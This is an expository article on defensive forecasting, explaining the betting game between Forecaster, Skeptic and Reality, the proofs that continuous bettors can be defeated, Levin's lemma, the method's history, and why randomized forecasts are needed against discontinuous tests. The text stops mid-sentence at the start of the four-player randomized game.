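# Defensive forecasting: probability forecasts that a chosen class of bettors cannot exploit

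## Forecasting as a betting game

Defensive forecasting is a method for assigning probabilities to yes-or-no events, such as whether it will rain tomorrow. The forecaster imagines an opponent who bets against the forecasts by a known rule, and picks each probability so that this opponent cannot gain, whatever happens next. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, in *Defensive Forecasting*, proved that such a probability always exists if the opponent's bets change only slightly when the forecast changes slightly. They assumed nothing about how the outcomes arise, so the result holds whether the outcomes follow stable laws or someone chooses each one to make the forecaster fail.

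The method grew out of game-theoretic probability, which builds probability theory from bets. The standard theory, which the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov put into its modern form in 1933, treats a probability as the size of a set of possible outcomes. Game-theoretic probability treats it as a price. If the chance of rain is 70 percent, a ticket that pays 1 if it rains and nothing otherwise costs 0.7. In 1939, the mathematician Jean Ville worked out how bets at such prices can test a claim about probabilities. In the 1980s, the statistician A. P. Dawid added a framework for judging forecasters from their track record alone. Ville's and Dawid's work inspired the theory that Shafer and Vovk built in *Probability and Finance* (2001) and developed further in *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Probability and Finance* (2019).

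A single probability forecast is hard to refute. If the forecaster gives rain a 70 percent chance and the day stays dry, the forecaster can reply that a dry day had a 30 percent chance. Only a long record can count against the forecasts, and betting measures how much it counts. A doubter trades at the forecaster's prices, and the more money the doubter makes, the stronger the evidence against the forecasts.

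### The rules

The game has three players. Forecaster announces probabilities, Skeptic bets at them, and Reality decides what happens. Skeptic starts with a capital of 1, and every round runs in the same order:

1. Reality announces an object x, meaning whatever information is on hand before the forecast (today's air pressure and wind, say).
2. Forecaster announces p, a number from 0 to 1, as the probability that the event will happen.
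3. Skeptic announces a stake s, which can be any positive or negative number.
4. Reality announces the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.
5. Skeptic's capital changes by s(y − p).

The stake s is the number of tickets Skeptic buys. Each ticket costs p and pays y, so Skeptic gains s(1 − p) if the event happens and loses sp if it does not. If s is negative, Skeptic sells tickets instead, collecting p for each and paying out 1 for each if the event happens. Skeptic will buy if he thinks the forecast is too low and sell if he thinks it is too high.

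All moves are public. Skeptic sees the forecast before betting, and Reality sees both the forecast and the bet before choosing the outcome. The rules do not use a true probability, and none needs to exist.

Skeptic may not make a bet that could take its capital below zero. With capital K and forecast p, Skeptic can buy at most K/p tickets or sell at most K/(1 − p). For example, with a capital of 1 and a forecast of 0.9, Skeptic can buy about 1.1 tickets or sell 10.

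The restriction is there because of an old casino trick. Suppose Forecaster correctly gives a fair coin a probability of 0.5. A gambler who bets 1 on heads, doubles the bet after every loss and stops at the first win will finish 1 ahead as soon as heads comes up, so long as credit never runs out. After ten losses in a row, this gambler is 1,023 down and needs another 1,024 for the next toss. The eventual profit is not evidence about the coin. The danger is harder to see in less crude systems. Dimitrov and Shafer (2025), in *The martingale index*, studied the d'Alembert, a popular nineteenth-century system, at an American roulette wheel where the house keeps more than 5 percent of the average bet. A gambler who follows it and stops on tripling the initial stake comes out ahead over 90 percent of the time, but the losses in the remaining cases are huge.

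### A forecaster who always says 90 percent

Suppose Forecaster announces 0.9 every day and the event happens every other day. Skeptic decides the price is too high and each day sells one ticket per unit of capital, so s = −K.

When the event does not happen, Skeptic keeps the 0.9 collected on each ticket, and the capital grows by a factor of 1.9. When it does happen, Skeptic collects 0.9 and pays out 1 on each ticket, which leaves 0.9 of the capital. Over two days, one of each kind, the capital grows by a factor of 1.9 × 0.9 = 1.71. It reaches about 14.6 after ten days and about 214 after twenty, though Skeptic never risked more than the original 1.

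If the forecasts had been right, the same bets would have broken even on average. A 10 percent chance of multiplying the capital by 1.9 and a 90 percent chance of multiplying it by 0.9 give an expected factor of 0.19 + 0.81 = 1.

How much Skeptic makes also depends on the size of the stake. By selling the full 10 tickets per unit of capital, Skeptic would multiply the money by ten on each day without the event, but would lose all of it on the first day with one and could never bet again. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, call this "betting the farm" and insist on avoiding it. Selling about 4.4 tickets per unit of capital would have multiplied the money by 2.78 every two days and left Skeptic with more than 27,000, far more than selling one would have.

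The figure of 4.4 comes from a general fact about bets, which *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019) explains. For each outcome, multiply the factor by which the bet changes the capital by the forecast probability of that outcome. The products are always a set of probabilities, and they are the rival forecast implicit in the bet. If Skeptic sells one ticket per unit of capital, they are 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the event and 1.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 against it, so Skeptic is betting as if the right forecast were 81 percent. Selling 4.4 tickets per unit of capital is betting as if it were 50 percent, which matches the record. The capital is then the likelihood ratio, a standard statistical measure of how much better the rival forecast fits the outcomes.

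A Skeptic who bet the wrong way would have lost money against these bad forecasts. For instance, a Skeptic who buys one ticket per unit of capital has 11 percent of the money left after two days. One bettor's poor result is therefore weak evidence that the forecasts are good, since another bettor might have made a lot of money against them.

### Why a large capital counts against the forecasts

Vovk and colleagues justify using bets to test forecasts with two facts, which they call validity and universality. Validity means that a bettor is unlikely to get rich against correct forecasts. If each forecast is the true probability of the event given everything that has happened so far, then for any positive C, the probability that Skeptic's capital ever reaches C is at most 1/C.

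The bound follows because no stake has an expected gain or loss against true probabilities, so the expected capital after each round equals the capital before it. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. (The word first meant a casino betting system, such as doubling after losses, and Ville applied it to the capital that the system produces.) If Skeptic stops betting as soon as the capital reaches C, the expected capital is still 1 after every round. The cases in which the capital has reached C contribute at least C times their probability to that expectation, and the other cases cannot reduce it because the capital is never negative. The probability of reaching C is therefore at most 1/C. Statisticians call this result Ville's inequality.

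If 0.9 was the right probability every day in the example, the inequality means that the capital had at most a 1 in 214 chance, a little under half a percent, of ever reaching 214. This bound covers the whole game, so anyone may check the capital daily and stop whenever they like. Ordinary significance tests do not allow this, although researchers often do it anyway. Ramdas and colleagues cite an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56 percent admitted to checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data.

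The last step of the proof requires that the bettor never go into debt. If capital could go negative, a bettor could combine a very likely small profit with a very unlikely enormous debt, and the average would still be 1. Wang, Koolen and Ramdas (2024), in *Testing by betting while borrowing and bargaining*, asked whether a higher threshold could make up for letting the bettor borrow. Without borrowing, a tester who accepts a 5 percent risk of rejecting correct forecasts can reject them once the capital reaches 20. They found that if borrowing is possible and the threshold depends only on the total debt, the threshold has to exceed 20 even in games where the bettor never borrows. A threshold that depends on the whole history of borrowing avoids this increase, but it works by scaling the capital back to what the same bets would have earned without loans, so the loans add nothing to the evidence.

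How much Skeptic's capital must grow before Forecaster should worry is a matter of judgment. *The Language of Betting* suggests that multiplying the money by 5 might merit attention and that a factor of 100 or 1,000 might settle the matter, though luck is always a possible explanation. Shafer (2008), in *What is risk?*, connects such thresholds with Cournot's principle, which says that an event of very small probability, singled out in advance, will not happen. The mathematician Émile Borel put impossibility "on the human scale" at odds of less than one in a million. In betting terms, nobody should expect to multiply their capital a millionfold without risking bankruptcy. Against the forecaster who always says 90 percent, Skeptic achieves a millionfold gain by day 52, selling one ticket at a time.

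### Why bets can do the work of any test

Validity leaves open whether some other statistical test would catch faults in the forecasts that bets would miss. Ville's theorem, the source of universality, shows that none would. In a standard test, a statistician picks in advance an event A that is improbable if the forecasts are right, and rejects the forecasts if A happens. Ville showed that for any event A with probability below ε, Skeptic has a strategy that takes the capital above 1/ε whenever A happens.

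When a fixed number of rounds settles whether A has happened, Skeptic bets so that the capital after each round equals the probability of A given the outcomes so far, divided by the original probability of A. The capital starts at 1. It ends at 1 divided by the original probability of A if A happens, and at zero if A fails. Skeptic's stake in each round is the difference between the two values the capital would take after the next outcome.

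*How to base probability theory on perfect-information games* (Shafer, Vovk and Chychyla, 2009) retells a small example of how a probability corresponds to a betting strategy, which Blaise Pascal found in 1654 while corresponding with Pierre Fermat. Peter and Paul are playing for 64 pistoles, and Paul needs to win both of the next two rounds, each an even chance. Pascal valued Paul's position at 16 pistoles. Someone with 16 pistoles can bet them all on Paul winning the first round, bet the resulting 32 on the second, and finish with 64 if Paul wins both. This strategy multiplies the bettor's capital by 4 if an event of probability 1/4 happens.

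Ville was responding to an earlier, weaker betting test. In 1919 Richard von Mises had proposed that a sequence of coin tosses is random if the frequency of heads converges to a limit and no rule for selecting tosses in advance can change that limit. This corresponds to a gambler who can choose when to bet but not how much. *On the history of martingales in the study of randomness* (Bienvenu, Shafer and Shen, 2009) explains that Ville found this test accepts some sequences that it should reject. For any list of selection rules, some sequence satisfies all of them even though its frequency of heads approaches one half without ever dipping below it. A fair coin would produce such a sequence with probability zero, and a gambler who can vary the stakes can get rich betting on it.

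Ville's theorem assumes that the forecasts come from a complete probability model, which specifies what Forecaster would have announced after every possible history. Few real forecasters have such a model. A meteorologist, for example, looks at today's charts and announces a probability. Dawid's prequential principle avoids the assumption by requiring that a test use only the forecasts actually made and the outcomes that followed. Vovk (2009), in *Prequential probability*, showed that the match between bets and tests still holds under this principle. For any fault that can be seen in the record of forecasts and outcomes, the smallest starting capital with which Skeptic can be sure of reaching 1 whenever the fault appears equals the highest probability of the fault appearing under any forecasting model. The result requires technical conditions, which exclude nothing of practical interest.

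### Calibration and classes of bettors

Forecasters look for poor calibration more often than any other fault. Forecasts are calibrated if events forecast at 30 percent happen about 30 percent of the time, and likewise for every other percentage. The forecaster in the example is badly calibrated, since events forecast at 90 percent happened half the time. Skeptic can test calibration by betting only on rounds where the forecast is close to some chosen value.

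Calibration is a weak requirement. Vovk and colleagues point out that a forecaster can meet it perfectly while ignoring the objects x, however informative they are. In a town where it rains on 30 percent of days, a forecaster who announces 30 percent every morning is calibrated but of little use to anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. A Skeptic who used barometer readings to bet against these forecasts would soon make money.

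The faults that betting reveals thus depend on who is betting. Ville's theorem places no limit on how complicated Skeptic's strategy may be, and it guarantees some strategies that no computer can carry out. It therefore makes sense to sort strategies by how hard they are to carry out. A strategy is computable if some computer program can carry it out, however long it takes. Alonzo Church, Alan Turing and others made this idea precise in the 1930s, and Church used it in 1940 to specify which of von Mises's selection rules should count. *Algorithmic information theory and martingales* (2009) observes that the computable rules include nearly every rule anyone is likely to think of.

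Many computable strategies are still far too slow to use. A polynomial-time strategy is one whose running time in round n is at most a constant times some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. A strategy that compares every past round with every other takes about n² steps, or 2,500 at round 50. One that examines every subset of past rounds takes about 2ⁿ steps, or more than a thousand trillion at round 50.

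A forecaster is unexploitable relative to a class of strategies if no strategy in the class can raise its capital beyond a stated bound. This differs from coherence, the older requirement that a forecaster's prices never guarantee a bettor a profit. The forecaster who said 90 percent every day offered no guaranteed profit on any single day, but still lost heavily to a bettor who simply sold one ticket per unit of capital.

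## How a forecaster stops any continuous bettor

In the game described so far, Skeptic sees the forecast and then chooses a stake. Vovk and colleagues changed the order. After Reality names the object x, but before the forecast, Skeptic must now announce how many tickets to buy or sell at every possible price. This announcement must be a continuous function S, where S(p) is the stake if the forecast is p. Continuity means that a slight change in the forecast changes the stake only slightly. Forecaster then announces p, Reality announces y, and Skeptic's capital changes by S(p)(y − p).

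Vovk and colleagues proved that Forecaster can play this game so that Skeptic's capital, which starts at 1, never rises.

The new rules allow Skeptic to use any continuous betting strategy fixed in advance. Once the history and today's object are known, the stake depends only on the forecast p, and the function S(p) gives that stake. For example, suppose Skeptic stakes the current capital multiplied by the difference between the past frequency of rain and today's forecast. If it has rained on three of ten days and the capital is 1, then S(p) = 0.3 − p.

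Skeptic's bet has to be continuous only as a function of the current forecast. It can depend abruptly on the past. For instance, Skeptic may double the stake after every loss or bet only after two dry days in a row.

### The proof

Forecaster looks at the function S and follows one of three instructions:

- If S(p) is zero for some p, announce that p.
- If S is positive everywhere, announce 1.
- If S is negative everywhere, announce 0.

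These cases cover every possibility because, by the intermediate value theorem, a continuous function that is positive at one point and negative at another must equal zero somewhere between them.

In the first case, Skeptic's stake is zero, so the capital stays the same whatever happens.

In the second case, Skeptic would buy at any price, so Forecaster charges 1, the most a ticket can pay. Skeptic's capital changes by S(1)(y − 1). If the event happens, Skeptic gets the purchase price back. If it does not, Skeptic loses S(1).

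In the third case, Skeptic is willing to sell at any price, so Forecaster sets the price at 0 and Skeptic collects nothing for the tickets. Skeptic's capital changes by S(0)y, which is zero if the event does not happen. If it does, Skeptic has to pay out on every ticket, and the change is negative because S(0) is negative.

### Three rounds with numbers

| Round | Skeptic's function | Forecast | Stake | Change if y = 1 | Change if y = 0 |
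|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S(p) = 0.6 − p | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | S(p) = 0.2 + 0.3p | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 3 | S(p) = −0.4 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |

In round 1, Skeptic bets like someone who thinks the chance of rain is 0.6, buying tickets below that price and selling them above it. Forecaster therefore announces 0.6, since any other forecast would let Skeptic profit from one of the outcomes. At 0.5, Skeptic would buy 0.1 tickets and gain 0.05 if it rained. At 0.7, Skeptic would sell 0.1 tickets and gain 0.07 if it stayed dry.

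In round 2, Skeptic buys at every price, and buys more as the price goes up, so only a forecast of 1 rules out a gain. At a forecast of 0.99, Skeptic would buy 0.497 tickets and gain about 0.005 if it rained. In round 3, Skeptic sells 0.4 tickets regardless of the price, which at a forecast of 0 means giving them away. After the three rounds, Skeptic has a capital of 1 at best and 0.1 at worst.

The forecasts in rounds 2 and 3 look reckless, because a forecaster who calls rain certain and then sees a dry day would normally count as refuted. This Skeptic had already committed to buying, so could not profit from the mistake. Another bettor who sold one ticket at a price of 1 would have gained 1 that day, but the theorem covers only bettors whose functions Forecaster has taken into account.

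Defensive forecasts can do better against their Skeptic than the true probabilities would. Suppose the event is the toss of a fair coin and Skeptic always buys 0.2 tickets. If a forecaster correctly announces 0.5, Skeptic gains 0.1 on about half the tosses. A defensive forecaster announces 1 every time, so Skeptic never gains anything.

Some functions leave Forecaster a choice. If S(p) = p − 0.6, Skeptic sells when the price is low and buys when it is high. Forecasts of 0, 0.6 and 1 are all safe against this function. Under the instructions above, Forecaster picks 0.6, where the stake is zero. Perdomo and Recht (2025), in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, use a variant in which Forecaster checks the two ends first. Forecaster announces 1 if S(1) is zero or positive, and otherwise announces 0 if S(0) is zero or negative. If neither condition holds, S is positive at 0 and negative at 1,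 so it must be zero somewhere in between, and Forecaster searches for that point. In the example, Forecaster would announce 1. An advantage of this variant is that Forecaster never has to establish whether S is positive everywhere or negative everywhere.

### What Forecaster needs to know

The theorem needs no assumption about Reality because Skeptic gains nothing from either outcome at the forecast that Forecaster picks. This holds even if Reality is hostile, sees the forecast first and conspires with Skeptic.

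Forecaster needs no data or theory about the weather, because the forecast is computed entirely from Skeptic's betting function. A barometer reading can affect the forecast only if Skeptic's bets depend on it. In that case the function changes with the reading, and the forecast usually changes too.

Vovk and colleagues also dropped the rule that Skeptic may not risk going into debt. Being able to borrow doesn't help Skeptic against a defensive forecaster, because Skeptic never wins a round. Even doubling the bet after each loss fails, since it depends on winning eventually.

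Forecaster does need to know Skeptic's function for the current round. Suppose Skeptic has chosen either S = 0.2 or S = −0.2 and keeps the choice secret. The only safe forecast is 1 against the first function and 0 against the second. A forecast of 0.5 lets Skeptic gain 0.1 with either function if Reality picks the right outcome, and any other forecast could let Skeptic gain more.

Forecaster does not need to know the functions for later rounds. Vovk points out in *Predictions as statements and decisions* that Skeptic may reveal the strategy one round at a time, choosing each function at the last moment in light of everything that has happened, without any overall plan. If Skeptic is a computer program, Forecaster can run it on the history to find out what it would bet at different forecasts. A human Skeptic would have to hand over a schedule of quantities and prices, as bidders do in some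 auctions.

The remaining assumption is continuity. If Skeptic's stake can jump from buying to selling without passing through zero, there may be no safe forecast.

### More than two outcomes

Many forecasts concern more than two possibilities. If tomorrow will bring sun, cloud or rain, a forecast P consists of three probabilities that add up to 1. The possible forecasts form a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one outcome, each edge contains the forecasts that rule out one outcome, and the interior contains the forecasts that give all three some chance.

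Skeptic's bet is a function F(y, P), the amount Skeptic gains if Forecaster announces P and the outcome is y. Bets must be fair or worse at Forecaster's own prices. If we weight Skeptic's gain on each outcome by the probability that P assigns to it, the total may not be positive:

Σ P(y) F(y, P) ≤ 0, for every forecast P.

Bets on a yes-or-no event always meet this condition. The gain is S(p)(1 − p) with probability p and −S(p)p with probability 1 − p, so the expected gain is zero.

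Suppose, for example, that Skeptic buys 0.3 tickets on sun and 0.3 on cloud and sells 0.2 on rain, whatever the prices. Forecaster can announce 50 percent for sun, 50 percent for cloud and 0 percent for rain. Skeptic then pays 0.3 for the sun and cloud tickets and collects nothing for the rain tickets. If the day is sunny or cloudy, Skeptic gets the 0.3 back and breaks even. If it rains, Skeptic loses the 0.3 and pays out another 0.2.

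A safe forecast also exists when the stakes vary with all three probabilities, though this is less obvious. Akimichi Takemura proved this, and Vovk states the result as Takemura's lemma: Forecaster can always prevent Skeptic's capital from rising, provided that the set of outcomes is compact and the bets are lower semicontinuous. Every finite set of outcomes is compact. So is the set of temperatures from −50 to 50 degrees, including both ends, but the set of all whole numbers is not. Lower semicontinuity is weaker than continuity. It allows Skeptic's gain on an outcome to be suddenly lower at one forecast than at the forecasts around it, but not suddenly higher. So if Skeptic fails to gain at a series of forecasts that converge to P, Skeptic also fails to gain at P.

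One proof works by labelling points. Say that a forecast is safe for sun if Skeptic does not gain when the day is sunny, and likewise for cloud and rain. Forecaster wants a forecast that is safe for all three. The steps are as follows:

1. Divide the triangle of forecasts into many small triangles. Label each of their corner points with an outcome for which that forecast is safe, using only outcomes to which the forecast gives some probability. A suitable label always exists, because if Skeptic gained on every outcome with positive probability, the bet would be better than fair.
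2. Look at the boundary of the big triangle. The corner that stands for certain sun can only have the label "sun", and a point on the edge between sun and cloud can only have one of those two labels.
3. Apply Sperner's lemma, a result in combinatorics. If the labels on the boundary follow this pattern, at least one small triangle has all three labels at its corners.
4. Repeat with smaller and smaller triangles. Some of the triangles with three labels close in on a single forecast, and by lower semicontinuity this forecast is safe for all three outcomes.

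With only two outcomes, the triangle becomes the line from 0 to 1. The point 0 is labelled "dry" and the point 1 is labelled "wet", so some two neighbouring points along the line have different labels. As the points get closer together, such pairs approach a forecast that is safe whether the outcome is wet or dry. This one argument replaces the three cases of the earlier proof, although it is less useful for finding the forecast.

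When there are infinitely many outcomes, the same reasoning gives a safe forecast for any finite set of them. By compactness, some forecast is then safe for all of them at once.

Vovk gives a shorter proof that uses a theorem by the mathematician Ky Fan. Let φ(Q, P) be Skeptic's average gain if Forecaster announces P but the outcomes follow the probabilities Q. The rule about fair bets means that φ(P, P) is never positive. By Ky Fan's theorem, there is then a forecast P* for which φ(Q, P*) is not positive for any Q. Since Q can give any single outcome probability 1, Skeptic cannot gain on any outcome when Forecaster announces P*.

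The result can fail without compactness. Gács, in *Uniform test of algorithmic randomness over a general space*, found a bettor who beats every forecast when the outcome can be any whole number. The bettor wagers that the number will be larger than the forecast makes likely. The payoff is at least k if Forecaster gave the numbers below the outcome a combined probability of more than 1 − 1/2ᵏ. According to the forecast, the chance of this is less than 1/2ᵏ, so the bet costs no more than 1 at fair prices. However, any forecast has to put nearly all of its probability below some finite number, so Reality can make the payoff as large as it likes by choosing a large enough number. To stop this bettor, Forecaster would need to keep moving the probability to larger numbers without end.

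The theorem applies again if we add "infinity" to the list of outcomes, because the enlarged set is compact. However, a safe forecast may then put some of its probability on infinity, which never occurs. Vovk (2007), in *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting*, considers compactness a mild restriction because we can enlarge many other sets of outcomes in a similar way.

### Levin's lemma

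Leonid Levin stated essentially the same result in terms of statistical tests in *Uniform tests of randomness* (1976), thirty years before this work. He belonged to Kolmogorov's school in Moscow, which was trying to define what it means for an outcome to look random.

A test of randomness in Levin's sense gives a score t(ω, P) to each pair of an outcome ω and a probability forecast P. A high score counts against the forecast. Scores must be nonnegative and lower semicontinuous, and for every P the average score must be at most 1 if the outcomes follow P. These properties make the score the final capital of a bettor who starts with 1 and cannot go into debt.

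Levin's lemma says that for any such test on a compact set of outcomes, some forecast P has a score of at most 1 whatever the outcome. Someone who knows the test in advance can therefore find a forecast that always passes it. Takemura's lemma follows by treating Skeptic's gain as the score minus 1. The average gain is then at most zero, and a forecast that keeps the score from exceeding 1 also keeps Skeptic from gaining.

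In the case that interested Levin, ω is an entire infinite sequence of zeros and ones, so P is a probability model for the whole future, which the forecaster has to choose at the start. Vovk sees two drawbacks in using this for forecasting round by round. A suitable P may take a great deal of computation to find, and it must also assign probabilities to the objects x, such as tomorrow's barometer reading, which a weather forecaster would rather take as given. Takemura's version avoids both problems because Forecaster only has to deal with the next outcome. Levin, however, wanted a probability measure that would pass all computable tests at once, rather than a defence against one test.

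Levin's three-page article contained no proofs and gave the lemma in a footnote. Gács reports that he could not verify every claim, but he reproduced most of them with a modified definition of a test. He also published a full proof of the lemma, using a version of Sperner's lemma. *A Randomness Test Formalism for Neutral Measures and Beyond* (2026), which revisits whether every test has a measure that passes it, still cites Gács's lecture notes for the details of the argument.

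### Who found it, and when

Levin submitted the article in June 1975, but the idea did not influence forecasting for decades. In 1998, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed that a forecaster who randomizes can always be calibrated. According to Vovk, they worked independently of Levin.

The next discovery came from game theory. In *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium* (2008, first presented in 2004), Kakade and Foster hoped to show that players in a repeated game who all see and respond to a public forecast would approach Nash equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. A randomized forecast was awkward because the forecaster has to keep it hidden until Reality has moved, so they looked for a method that always produces one definite forecast.

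Their algorithm records past errors (outcome minus forecast) at each point of a grid of possible forecasts. To assess a new candidate forecast p, it averages the errors recorded at the grid points around p and moves p by that amount. If earlier forecasts near p were too low, p moves up. The algorithm announces a forecast that this rule leaves unchanged, called a fixed point. Such a forecast exists by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which applies to any continuous function that maps a region such as a solid triangle into itself.

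In betting terms, the averaged error is the stake of a Skeptic who buys where past forecasts were too low and sells where they were too high. At a fixed point this stake is zero, as in the first case of the proof by Vovk and colleagues. Kakade and Foster handled the other two cases differently. They extended the range of forecasts slightly, for example to probabilities a little below 0, so that a fixed point always exists, and then moved the result to the nearest valid forecast.

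Because the stake is always zero, past errors cannot build on one another. Before the final adjustment to proper forecasts, the squares of the average errors, summed over the grid, total at most 9/T after T rounds. By making the grid finer over time, Kakade and Foster obtained a forecaster that passes every calibration test with a sufficiently smooth test function, on every sequence of outcomes. According to *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022), procedures with this guarantee can in turn be used to find fixed points of arbitrary continuous functions, so the use of a fixed-point theorem in Kakade and Foster's proof was not incidental.

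Takemura made the corresponding observation about betting in 2004, after hearing Shafer speak at the University of Tokyo that May. Vovk and Shafer already had a method for passing any given set of statistical tests, but it depended on randomization. The Rutgers–Royal Holloway research group's *Working Papers* include a first version of *Defensive Forecasting* from September 2004, and Vovk and colleagues presented the paper at a workshop on artificial intelligence and statistics the following January. The paper covered only yes-or-no events and left the extension to more outcomes for further research.

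The paper described Kakade and Foster's approach as similar but did not cite Levin. Vovk credited Levin in two papers in 2007. *Defensive forecasting for optimal prediction with expert advice* attributes the lemma for yes-or-no events to Levin and Takemura jointly. The other paper describes the method as essentially Levin's, later rediscovered by Kakade and Foster and by Takemura's group. Levin had the mathematical core first, and in a more general form than the 2005 theorem. Vovk and colleagues added the betting game played one round at a time, in which Forecaster needs to know only Skeptic's next bet.

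## Why the bets must be continuous, and what randomizing adds

Without continuity, the defence can fail completely. In 1985, the statisticians David Oakes and A. P. Dawid each showed that no rule for announcing one definite probability per round is calibrated on every sequence of outcomes. In Dawid's construction, Reality sees the forecast and then makes the event happen exactly when the forecast is below 0.5.

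### A bettor who wins every round

Suppose Skeptic knows how Reality plays, buys 0.2 tickets whenever the forecast is below 0.5 and sells 0.2 tickets otherwise.

| Forecast | Stake | Outcome | Skeptic's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 0.49 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.102 |
| 0.5 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.7 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 1 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

Skeptic gains at least 0.1 whatever Forecaster announces. The three instructions for finding a safe forecast do not help, because this betting function takes both positive and negative values but is never zero.

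With larger stakes, Skeptic can double the capital every round. In *Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible*, Vovk and Shafer (2005) have Skeptic buy K/(1 − p) tickets if the forecast p is below 0.5 and sell K/p otherwise, where K is the current capital. At a forecast of 0.4 and a capital of 1, Skeptic pays 0.67 for 1.67 tickets and gets 1.67 back. Starting from 1, Skeptic has 1,024 after ten rounds and never risks more than the current capital. Vovk and Shafer trace the argument to at least 1963, when the philosopher Hilary Putnam used it.

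The outcomes that defeat a forecaster can be very simple. Suppose a forecaster uses Laplace's rule, which adds one imaginary day with the event and one without it to the record, then gives the event's resulting frequency as the forecast. Against Dawid's Reality, the first six forecasts are 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.43, and the outcomes are 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. The outcomes simply alternate, but this forecaster never gives the actual outcome a probability above 0.5. Vovk (2006), in *Defensive forecasting and competitive on-line prediction*, notes more generally that such a sequence looks computable, so another program could predict it perfectly, while the forecasting algorithm is always wrong.

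### What a defensive forecaster does

Now suppose Reality uses the same strategy against a defensive forecaster whose Skeptic tests calibration with a stake that varies continuously with the forecast. The stake is a weighted sum of the errors (outcome minus forecast) of earlier forecasts within 0.03 of the current one, much as in Kakade and Foster's algorithm. An error has full weight if the two forecasts are equal, and its weight falls steadily to zero at a distance of 0.03. Forecaster announces the safe forecast closest to 0.5, or the lower one if two are equally close.

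| Round | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.470 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.485 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.495 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.511 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.498 | 1 |

Reality still picks the outcome on the opposite side of 0.5 from the forecast, but Skeptic has gained nothing because the stake was zero in every round. Vovk and colleagues considered a Skeptic who combines many such checks, using windows that cover every possible forecast and include arbitrarily narrow ones. Against Dawid's Reality, the defensive forecasts then converge to 0.5.

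In the long run, the event happens on about half of the days, which matches forecasts of roughly 0.5. But it happens after every forecast below 0.5 and after no others. To see this pattern, an observer has to tell 0.4999 from 0.5, and needs more and more decimal places as the forecasts get closer to 0.5. Vovk and colleagues conclude that no observer who measures forecasts with finite precision can detect the pattern. The same difficulty arises in logical induction, a method for pricing mathematical sentences, with a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 0.5.

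### Is continuity a reasonable condition?

Vovk and Shafer defend the condition by arguing that nobody can carry out a discontinuous strategy. A computer can only read a real number through approximations, perhaps to within 0.01 and then to within 0.0001. If the forecast is exactly 0.5, no approximation ever settles whether it is below 0.5, so a program that bets only once this is settled never bets. More generally, computable functions are always continuous, a fact Vovk calls Brouwer's principle.

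This defence assumes that forecasts are real numbers with unlimited decimals, but published forecasts are rounded. If Forecaster has to announce a whole percentage, Skeptic can easily tell 49% from 50%, and the bettor in the first table above wins every round. Continuity protects Forecaster only if Forecaster can choose between forecasts that are too close together for Skeptic to tell apart.

The usual tests also have sharp thresholds. Analysts normally check calibration by dividing the range from 0 to 1 into intervals and comparing the forecasts in each interval with the outcomes. Vovk and Shafer give an example with boundaries at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Any forecaster who announces definite probabilities, including a defensive one, fails this test against Dawid's Reality.

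But there is good reason to distrust sharp tests. Ji and Gu (2026) point out in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* that the standard measure of calibration can change a lot when the forecasts barely do. Suppose an event happens on 50 of 100 days and the forecast is always 0.5. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated. If we change each one by a different tiny amount, every forecast becomes its own category with a single outcome, and each is wrong by about 0.5. The total error jumps from 0 to about 50, although the forecasts are as useful as before.

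Continuity is harder to justify when a decision has a threshold, such as carrying an umbrella if the chance of rain is above 70 percent. Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, argue that close to the threshold it hardly matters which action we take, so we could switch between them gradually, for example by randomizing. They conclude that a decision maker who does so needs only continuous calibration.

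This reply works only if the switch is gradual. Suppose getting wet is a loss of 1 and carrying an umbrella is a loss of 0.5, so a traveller carries one whenever the chance of rain is at least 0.5. Against Dawid's Reality, with forecasts close to 0.5 and rain on half of the days, the traveller gets wet every time it rains and carries the umbrella every time it is dry. The average loss is 0.75 a day, compared with 0.5 for ignoring the forecasts and always carrying the umbrella. A traveller who tosses a coin when the forecast is very close to 0.5 also loses 0.5 on average, provided that Reality cannot see the coin. A sharp threshold is therefore harmless if the rain does not depend on the forecast, but it can increase the average loss if it does.

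### Do natural laws of probability have continuous strategies?

The tests that matter in probability theory may all be continuous, even if some others are not. Vovk and colleagues conjectured that every natural result of classical probability theory leads to a continuous betting strategy that makes Skeptic rich if the outcomes violate the result. For example, the simplest strategy for the law of large numbers stakes a fixed fraction of the capital regardless of the forecast, so it is continuous. In 2006, Vovk described it as an "empirical fact" that the strategies constructed for all kinds of limit theorems are continuous.

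This evidence comes from particular cases, and nobody can prove the conjecture without first defining "natural". The Dawid–Oakes example shows that the conjecture is true only if the definition excludes calibration with a sharp boundary. Such calibration is a law of probability. If forecasts are the true probabilities, the average error on rounds with forecasts below 0.5 tends to zero as such rounds accumulate, and the same is true of the other rounds. Suppose some continuous strategy made Skeptic rich whenever this law failed. Forecaster could defend against that strategy, so Skeptic would never get rich and the law would always hold. But Dawid's Reality can break the law against any forecaster who announces definite probabilities, so no such strategy can exist.

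### Hiding the forecast from Reality

Forecaster can keep the sharp tests by giving up definite forecasts. Foster and Vohra, in *Asymptotic Calibration*, treated forecasting as a game against Nature, which Nature wins if the forecaster may not randomize. They let the forecaster draw each forecast at random, so that Nature knows the chances but not the result. Vovk and Shafer turned this idea into a betting game with a fourth player, Random Number Generator. Each round runs as follows:

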